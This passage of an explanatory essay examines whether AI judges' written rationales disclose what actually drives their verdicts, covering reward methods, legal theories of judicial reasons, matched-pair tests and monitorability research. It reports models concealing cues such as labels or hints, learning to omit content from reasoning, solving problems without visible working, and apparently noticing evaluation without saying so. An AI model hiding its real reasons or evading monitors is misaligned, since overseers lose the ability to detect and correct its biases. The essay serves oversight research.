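Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. A judge may notice good points that the experts left out, so this score doesn't mean that most of the model's reasons were bad. The measure is more useful for comparing judges. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but matched far fewer of the human reasons. Using a stronger model to do the matching barely changed the scores.

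The paper uses "deceptive alignment" to describe judges that reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so it can pursue a different goal later. Nothing in these results suggests such a plan. If the better answer happens to contain emoji, a judge can earn full reward by praising the emoji without intending to mislead.

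To train better judges, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a reward for the rationale by a reward for the verdict, so a wrong verdict earns nothing. The rationale's reward is higher when the matching reasons come first. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. At the first match, one reason out of one has matched, and at the next, two out of three have, so the reward is

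(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the judge moves the unmatched reason to the end, the reward rises to (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5.

The larger of the two judges trained this way reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences and resist stylistic biases, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge and reasoning. The same model trained only on verdicts scored 84.9% and 75.7%.

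On HelpSteer3, agreement with human reasons had fallen from 25% to 21% under verdict-only training, but it rose to 37% with the combined reward. Little of this gain transferred to creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons. Agreement there was 24% before training, 17% after verdict-only training and 25% with the combined reward. The combined reward therefore prevented a decline but barely raised agreement above its starting level, perhaps because the judge had partly learned what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

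When Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the rationale, the judge gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons. So even when a judge gives its reasons first and they resemble those of experts, its verdict may not follow from them.

### Critiques from people and from a stronger model

Wang, Wang and colleagues compare only the main arguments, so that a judge gains nothing by matching minor complaints. GPT-5-mini extracts these arguments from the human critique and the judge's critique, and a correct verdict earns a bonus if the two sets overlap enough. On 49 critiques that the researchers labeled themselves, this method agreed with their labels 86% of the time, compared with 49% when they simply asked GPT-5-mini whether each critique was correct.

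Because human critiques are expensive, a second model was trained to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human critique, and it was updated as the judge's writing changed. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, rewarding critiques raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and its rationale makes the main points of a reference rationale. The paper uses "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict whose rationale fails this test. On HelpSteer3, such cases rose from 40.0% to 46.9% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts after training that rewarded only correct verdicts, but fell to 29.2% after R-Align training. A model trained using the R-Align judge's preferences averaged 61.7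 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained using the verdict-only judge's preferences.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference rationales, and its prompt already contained the correct verdict. These rationales are therefore post hoc, and a judge that imitates them learns how a capable model argues for a known result. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the rationales on the benchmark, which may partly explain why it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, at 5.6%.

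### Checking the argument itself

Sun and colleagues designed DeCert to work without reference rationales. Following a template, the judge makes an observation about each answer on each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, and explains which answer wins on that criterion. It then combines these results into a verdict. A program converts the judgment into a graph that links each conclusion to the claims that support it. For instance, an observation that answer B contains a calculation error might support the conclusion that answer A is more correct.

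To score soundness, a checking model rates whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claim follows from earlier ones, then multiplies the two ratings. No claim can score higher than the weakest claim it rests on, so a false observation lowers the score of every conclusion that depends on it. Each criterion gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim, and the soundness score is a weighted geometric mean of the criterion scores.

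To score coverage, a model first lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. It sees the two answers but not the rationale. A rationale earns credit for each issue it addresses with a sound claim, with more credit for important issues. The list is a weak point because, in a test on 500 comparisons, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the lists used in training, found only 29% of the issues in the human annotations.

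The third score measures whether the stated reasons are enough to support the verdict:

support = (1 + m) / 2

m = lowest possible value of v(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …)

Here v is +1 if the judge chose A and −1 if it chose B. Each w is a criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each d ranges from −1 if B is better on that criterion to +1 if A is better, with 0 for a tie. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the formula uses the value of d least favorable to the verdict.

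Take the two explanations of why the sky is blue, with invented weights of 0.40 for accuracy, 0.35 for suitability for a ten-year-old and 0.25 for completeness. The judge chooses B, so v = −1. It writes that both answers are accurate (d = 0) and that B is more complete because it covers sunsets (d = −1), but it doesn't discuss suitability. The least favorable possibility is that A is more suitable (d = +1), so

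m = −(0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1)) = −0.10

and support is 0.45. A score below 0.5 means that the stated reasons leave room for the other verdict. If the judge also establishes that the answers suit a child equally well, m becomes 0.25 and support rises to about 0.63. If it can show that B suits a child better, m becomes 0.60 and support rises to 0.80.

Soundness, coverage and support are combined as a geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each comparison, Sun and colleagues generated eight judgments and trained the judge to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. A correct verdict always outranked an incorrect one, so the rationale scores mattered most when all eight verdicts were correct.

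One such comparison was about how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Response A gave the right answer, about 6.62 hours, while response B gave five minutes because of a unit error. A rationale for choosing A that identified the error scored 0.98. Another rationale for choosing A scored 0.49. It mainly cited A's presentation and described B's five minutes as "factually correct."

The table compares DeCert with verdict-only training on the same source data. The JudgeBench figures are position-consistent accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct only if the judge chooses the better answer in both orders.

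| Judge | RM-Bench: verdicts only | RM-Bench: DeCert | JudgeBench: verdicts only | JudgeBench: DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

With DeCert, the Llama judge gained 3.5 points on JudgeBench and 6.2 on RM-Bench compared with verdict-only training. The paper highlights a larger gain of 14.8 points in position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer3, but that is relative to the original Llama model.

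### A better argument or a truer account?

None of these rewards depends on how the judge reached its verdict. Suppose the judge chose B because of the physics teacher's label. It could raise its DeCert score by arguing more convincingly that B suits a child, while still following the label. The rationale would become sounder and more complete without revealing any more about why the judge chose B. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model that receives only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from post hoc rationalization.

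Training judges to give good reasons could even remove an honest admission of bias. Lai and colleagues illustrate spurious correctness with an example in which a user froze during a presentation. The judge prefers response A for its bullet points, while the reference prefers A for its empathy. If the bullet points did drive the verdict, the judge's rationale accurately disclosed a formatting bias. R-Align would penalize that rationale and reward one about empathy instead. This might teach the judge to value empathy or merely to mention it in rationales.

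Training can also make models that answer questions more likely to rely on information without mentioning it. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model algebra problems with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. The reward models they tested tended to penalize correct responses that admitted using them. After the Llama model was trained on those reward models' preferences, the share of problems it got right only when it had the solution, and without mentioning the solution, rose from 27% to 34%. Those figures use the majority answer from 16 attempts, and the rise was much smaller when the model always chose its most probable next token. Developers usually tell judges to ignore irrelevant features too, so a judge that admits to following a label also admits that it broke an instruction.

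On the other hand, better rationales came with better verdicts, which would be odd if the two were unrelated. On RM-Bench, DeCert raised the Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy by 6.2 points and its ordinary accuracy by 3.7, so the judge probably became less sensitive to the order of the answers, although its training included no swapped pairs. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. The Llama judge's rationale reflected the change in 88.9% of cases with DeCert, compared with 64.5% without it.

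This is some evidence that the written reasons affect the verdict, but there are other explanations. A judge has to detect a unit error before it can write about it, and it might then pick the winner because it detected the error, not because it wrote about it. The rationale would then name a real influence on the verdict without itself affecting the verdict. The DeCert judge also got additional training examples from the comparisons in which all eight verdicts were correct, and these may account for some of the improvement. Even a judge that has become better at finding errors may still follow a label when neither answer contains an error.

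### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could train two copies of one judge on the same comparisons, rewarding one only for its verdicts and the other for both its verdicts and its rationales. The researcher would then swap an expert label between answers and count how often each copy's verdict changed and how often its rationales mentioned the label. Finally, the researcher would delete any sentence that names the winner from each copy's rationales and run a transplant test on what remains. The table shows what different results would mean for the copy rewarded for its rationales, compared with the other.

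| Effect of the label | Effect of a transplanted rationale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Larger | The reasons have taken over some of the label's influence |
| About the same | Larger | The label may now act through more persuasive reasons |
| About the same | No larger | The judge argues better for verdicts it reaches much as before |

If neither copy's rationales mention the label, the omission is mostly accurate in the first case, as long as the remaining effect is small, but misleading in the other two. The second case also needs a check for a direct effect.

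Nobody appears to have run this full comparison on judges trained to write better rationales. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) includes a related test on a model that chooses between two actions in a simulated household. The researchers inserted a plausible but incorrect rationale for the worse action. The original model followed it in 81.75% of 400 cases, and the trained model in 28.25%. The trained model's accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without any reasoning, so it still made some use of its own reasoning.

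A judge may therefore keep its verdict despite a transplanted rationale because it has learned to detect bad arguments. The researcher could mistake this for evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the judge's own rationale, and so should transplant only sound rationales that emphasize different merits. For the blue-sky answers, one rationale could be that A is simple enough for a child, and the other that B also explains sunsets.

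### Rewarding disclosure or causal role directly

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) directly train question-answering models to disclose what influences their answers. They ask each question with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning given with the cue and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training makes the successful rewrites more likely.

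On a set of logic questions, training increased the second model's detection of cases in which a cue changed the answer from 12% to 87%. After training, it gave false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. The training also helped with kinds of cue the model had not seen before, but it did little for cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect.

A model trained this way may still follow the cue. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion and agreed with her, but didn't state that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it explained why eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view, and still answered that it wasn't wrong. The account became more honest but the answer did not improve, which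 is the reverse of what DeCert might do to the judge that follows a teacher's label. An overseer might well prefer the honest account, because it reveals a bias that someone can fix.

Ferreira and colleagues added the missing information to the reward model's input. When removing the cue changed the answer, they appended a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue. With one of the two reward models, this cut the share of misleading explanations after training from 25.0% to between 7.5% and 11.7% on a task about gender stereotypes. It made little difference on the algebra problems.

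Other researchers reward models for reasoning that affects their answers. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffle the lines of a model's reasoning and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes. They trained a small Gemma model on logic puzzles and number games, with an extra reward for correct answers that depended more on the order of the reasoning. When a hint changed its answer, the trained model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best competing method. This kind of reward may therefore also make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers, though the trained model still left most of the hints unmentioned.

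Shuffling suits puzzles, where each step depends on the one before. It would work less well for an AI judge, because a list of four faults in an answer supports the same verdict in any order. Yu and colleagues also measure the effect of shuffling on a frozen copy of the original model, so the reward isn't evidence that the model being trained relies on its own text.

*Why2Speak* (2026) instead adds a bonus to correct decisions when cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A model could exploit that bonus by starting with the wrong decision and then correcting itself.

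In the closest work on reward models, He and colleagues trained an explainer for scalar models. Training one version on which reasons had passed both editing tests raised its success rate from 32% to 48%. Developers could train an AI judge's own rationales the same way, by editing the feature that a rationale cites and rewarding the judge if the verdict changes as expected. This would discourage the judge from citing reasons that made no difference, but it would not penalize the judge for omitting the teacher's label. To discourage that omission, the training would also need to swap labels and reward the judge for reporting the label's effect on its verdict.

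## What may an overseer infer from a rationale?

Training can improve an AI judge's arguments without making its rationales more accurate about how it reached its verdicts. Some legal philosophers would see little wrong with that in a human judge. In their view, a judge writes an opinion to show that the decision is right, and how the judge reached it is a separate matter.

### Opinions that don't describe the decision

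Richard Wasserstrom gave the classic version of this defense in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He separated the process of discovery, in which a judge arrives at a result, from the process of justification, in which the judge shows that the law supports it. He imagined a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. That is a ridiculous way to look for a vaccine, but testing would still show whether the vaccine works. On this view, the legal realists had shown at most that judges discover results by hunch, and the results could still be justified.

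Vaccine tests offer protection because a useless vaccine would fail them. A legal argument offers similar protection only if a bad decision is hard to justify, but the judges Liu and Li studied found ordinary legal grounds for biased decisions.

Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) explains why a stated reason can matter regardless of what produced the decision. A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A judge who excludes a diary from evidence because it is private has taken a position on other private documents too, and must exclude the next one or explain the difference. Schauer treats this commitment as real, though stronger considerations can override it. Because of this commitment, a judge who can't foresee the later cases may be wiser to give no reason.

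Other people can enforce the commitment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge's reasons inform later decision-makers who treat the case as precedent, and how precedent can bind judges who disagree with it. Later judges follow what the first judge wrote because they cannot see what the first judge privately thought.

Neither defense requires the judge to be honest, and legal scholars disagree about whether judges also have a duty to be. David Shapiro argued in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) that they do, because every other restraint on judges depends on honesty. A statute or precedent does little to restrain a judge who feels free to believe one thing about it and write another. Micah Schwartzman, in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), bases the duty on legitimacy. Judges exercise power over people who may disagree with them, so they owe those people a justification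 that the judges themselves believe. A judge could meet that standard without listing everything that influenced the decision.

In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Mathilde Cohen considers when officials may give reasons that are not their own. The case for allowing this is easiest to see when several judges on a court agree on a result for different reasons. They may be able to issue a single opinion only if some of them sign arguments they don't find persuasive. A single opinion gives lower courts one clear rule to follow, and the losing side can still attack the argument on its merits.

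Sincerity is hard to assess in an AI judge, because nobody has a settled way to tell what the judge believes, or whether it believes anything. Disclosure is easier to test. Shapiro's concern also applies to AI judges whether or not they have beliefs, because an overseer who relies on rationales to find a judge's faults can't correct an influence that the rationales omit.

### Testimony, argument and commitment

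These debates suggest that an overseer can treat an AI judge's rationale as testimony about what caused the verdict, as an argument to check, or as a commitment to hold the judge to in later cases.

An overseer can treat a rationale as testimony about what drove a verdict only if the judge discloses the factors that influenced it. Evidence of disclosure has to come from experiments that change the factors a rationale cites or omits. A judge that discloses poorly overall may still be reliable on particular factors. For instance, tests may show that it reliably reports when an answer's factual errors decided the verdict, but those tests wouldn't show whether it reports the influence of labels or length.

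People often assume, without such tests, that a model's written reasoning describes what it computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers whose abstracts mentioned step-by-step reasoning. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on this assumption. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and it must meet the proper standards of argument. To show how a conclusion can fail to depend on the reasoning, they describe a model that correctly adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, to get 30. If the prompt falsely hints that the sum is 32, the model may copy 32 into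 its last step and never mention the hint.

That is a sensible standard for testimony, but the other uses don't need all of it. Someone checking the triangle argument could add the three numbers and reject the answer without knowing that a hint existed. An overseer can use a rationale as an argument even if disclosure is very poor, because this requires only the request, the two answers and enough knowledge to check the claims.

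A sound rationale does not by itself show that the verdict is right. In the blue-sky example, B also explains red sunsets and A is easier for a ten-year-old to follow, so a judge could write a sound rationale for either verdict. The overseer learns more by asking for the best case for the losing answer and comparing the two. If the case for the loser contains a false step, as it would for a wrong solution to an equation, the original rationale is good evidence that the verdict is right. If both cases hold up, the rationale shows only that the verdict is acceptable.

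Even if a rationale reveals little about what drove the verdict, it can commit the judge to applying the same reason in later cases. This works only if someone enforces the commitment. A human judge can remember earlier opinions and may be embarrassed to contradict them. An AI judge usually starts each comparison with no record of its earlier rationales, so the overseer has to put them in the prompt as precedents or check later verdicts against them. The reason must also be specific enough that a later verdict could clearly contradict it. "B is more thorough" commits the judge to very little, because the judge can call the next long answer padded.

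Suppose the judge's rationale for choosing B is that a curious child would ask about sunsets next. The overseer turns this into a rule: if two answers for a child are both correct and equally clear, prefer the one that anticipates the child's next question. The rule applies to 200 later comparisons, and in each one the overseer puts the teacher label on one of the two answers at random. In these invented results, the judge follows the rule in 95 of the 100 comparisons where the label is on the answer the rule favors, but in only 60 of the 100 where it is on the other answer.

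The 35-point gap shows that the label influenced the verdicts, although no rationale mentioned it. If the overseer had not recorded the labels, they would know only that the judge broke its own rule 45 times in 200, which is a useful warning but does not identify the cause.

Holding a judge to its stated reason can do harm if a cue biased that reason. Perhaps the judge praised the sentence about sunsets only because a teacher's label made B look better. If the overseer turns that reason into a rule and applies it to thousands of comparisons, the judge will become more consistent, but answers that go beyond the question will keep winning, even without a label. An overseer should therefore decide whether a rule is good before holding a judge to it.

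### What reading rationales cannot find

Suppose that moving a label changes 30% of a judge's verdicts and that no rationale ever mentions the label. Reading more rationales will not help. If a fraction a of rationales mention the label, the chance of finding at least one mention among n of them is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a judge mentions a preference in 1% of its rationales, someone who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding a mention. No number of rationales will contain one if the judge never mentions the preference, which is roughly the situation for someone looking for a preference about dates in Claude 3 Haiku's rationales.

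If an overseer finds no mention of labels in 300 rationales, the judge probably mentions them less than 1% of the time. The overseer still can't tell from this how often labels affect the judge's verdicts, which could be never or 30% of the time.

Silence is just as uninformative about a single verdict. Suppose the label decides 30% of verdicts, and the judge mentions it in 5% of those cases and in no others. After reading a rationale that doesn't mention the label, the overseer should put the probability that the label decided the verdict at

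(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) = 0.289

The rationale has lowered the probability from 30% to 28.9%.

A reader who already suspected the label could sort the rationales by which answer had it and notice that they tend to praise the labeled answer. Counting verdicts would give that reader the same result faster.

### The price of a matched pair

With matched pairs, an overseer can measure the label's effect without relying on the rationales at all. The number of pairs needed to estimate a shift rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

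n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a shift rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 pairs. The judge runs twice on each pair, for a total of 768 runs. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would require four times as many pairs.

The calculation assumes that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. If it doesn't, the overseer also has to repeat one version of each pair and subtract the rate of random changes. Suppose 18% of verdicts change when the label moves and 8% change when the prompt is repeated. The difference is again 10 percentage points, but both rates are uncertain. If the two kinds of change are unrelated, the same margin of error requires about 944 pairs and 2,832 runs.

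Finding out whether a cue has any effect can take far fewer pairs. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input and a cue changes 10% of its verdicts, 29 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. An overseer could screen many cues this way and save the larger samples for the cues that matter.

Even 2,832 runs are easier to arrange than an hour of federal judges' time on an invented appeal, but there are many possible cues to test. Measuring 50 of them separately with 384 pairs each takes 19,200 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, two or three cues with no effect would be expected to look influential by chance. Some cues may also work only in combination, such as a confident tone in a long answer, and 50 cues can form 1,225 combinations of two. Even a very large sample can't reveal the influence of a cue that nobody thought to include.

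### Choosing a method

To help choose which cues to test, an overseer can fit a regression profile to verdicts the judge has already given. If answer length, numbered lists and statements of confidence all predict the verdicts, those are the cues to test first with matched pairs. Reading the comparisons that the regression predicts badly may reveal others. For example, if the judge preferred a short, plain answer in 40 of them and most of those answers opened by complimenting the user, compliments are another cue to test.

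| Method | What it detects | Access it needs | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression profile | Features that predict verdicts over many comparisons | Stored answers and verdicts | Features nobody measured, and whether a feature caused the verdicts or only accompanied something that did |
| Matched pairs | Whether a chosen cue changes verdicts, and how often | Permission to run the judge on edited inputs | Cues nobody tested, and whether a cue worked through the rationale |
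| Text replacement | Whether changing the rationale changes the verdict | The ability to supply the text before the verdict, and ideally to see the verdict's probability | Influences that bypass the text, and whatever slanted the original rationale |
| Activation probes | Information in the judge's internal activity that predicts a verdict or indicates a cue | The model's internal activity, and labeled examples for training the probe | Information the probe was not trained to find, and whether the judge uses what the probe finds |

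A company that buys access to a closed model can usually run the first two tests but often no others, because the developer may hide the thinking trace or prevent customers from supplying part of it. The customer can then measure how much a label affects the verdict, but not whether it does so through the judge's reasoning. The developer could run the other tests, and a large customer could reasonably ask for the results.

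The methods also suit different practical questions. An overseer needs only matched pairs to decide whether to remove labels from the prompt, but needs to combine them with text replacement to decide whether editing the rationales would correct the bias. Probes are most useful when the overseer suspects that a judge has detected something that its rationale omits.

### When the verdicts train another model

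A biased verdict read by one person can mislead that person once, but training another model on the judge's preferences can spread the bias to every answer that model writes.

Suppose that between two otherwise equal answers, a judge picks the one that opens with "As a physics teacher" 67% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a bonus of 0.7 in the answer's score. If direct preference optimization ran all the way to its theoretical optimum, and the opening had no connection with anything else the judge rewards, the result would be

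odds of the opening after training = odds before × exp(0.7 / β)

where β sets how tightly training ties the policy to the reference model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,100. A policy that began by claiming to be a physics teacher in 1% of its answers would end by doing so in about 92%. With β at 0.5, the figure would be only about 4%. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these are not forecasts, but they show how training can turn a moderate preference in the judge into a near-universal habit in the policy.

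Checking the arguments in the rationales would not prevent this. When two answers are about equally good, the judge can give a sound rationale for either, so it could favor answers whose writers claim to be teachers in every close comparison without writing anything false. A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to invent credentials, even though each verdict was defensible on its own.

Wasserstrom's defense is least helpful when an AI judge's verdicts are used to train a policy. Later courts read a judge's opinion and apply its stated reasons, so the judge's private motive has limited influence on the law. But a policy trained on preferences receives only the verdicts.

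An overseer with a limited budget should first test cues that the policy can produce, such as length, tone and claims of expertise. The policy can't reproduce a label that the developer's software attaches to an answer. Such labels mostly add noise to training if they are unrelated to the answers' content, but if longer answers tend to receive them, the policy may learn to write longer answers.

The overseer can also find cues to test in the policy's writing. If the policy claimed a credential in 1% of its answers before training and does so in 20% afterwards, the overseer has a reason to test credentials even if no rationale mentioned them. The overseer should also repeat the tests during training, because the updated policy will write kinds of answers that the judge had not seen when it was first tested.

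### Reasoning that models no longer write down

An overseer can look in a thinking trace for what a rationale omits. In Young's exam questions, the traces often mentioned a hint that the visible answers left out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers monitor such reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. By late 2026 there was evidence that models' visible reasoning was becoming less informative.

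The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organization that tests advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One concern is how much a model can work out without writing anything. According to institute estimates reported by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models managed only problems that would take those students about six minutes.

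Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute measured what models can do when instructed and did not measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

Developers have seen similar changes in their own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

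None of this work measured AI judges' rationales. But choosing between two short answers is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a capable judge may have little need to write anything before it decides. The findings also matter for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing the other's actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor is close to being an AI judge, and a person who reads its explanation for calling an action safe faces the same uncertainty about what produced that verdict.

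Matched pairs don't depend on a judge's written rationale, so they should remain useful as rationales become less informative. They could mislead if a judge recognizes the test and behaves differently. Overseers can reduce that risk by making small changes to real comparisons instead of inventing new ones.

Anthropic has also developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a list of numbers from the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but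 didn't say so, and the researchers supported this with other methods.

The reconstruction ties the description to the model's internal activity more directly than a reward for good arguments ties a rationale to a verdict. But training does not explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions, so a description could help the reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey argues that as more of a model's thinking goes unwritten, improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect internal activity directly becomes more urgent. Even if a description indicates that a judge noticed the teacher's label, the overseer still has to move the label to find out whether it affected the verdict.
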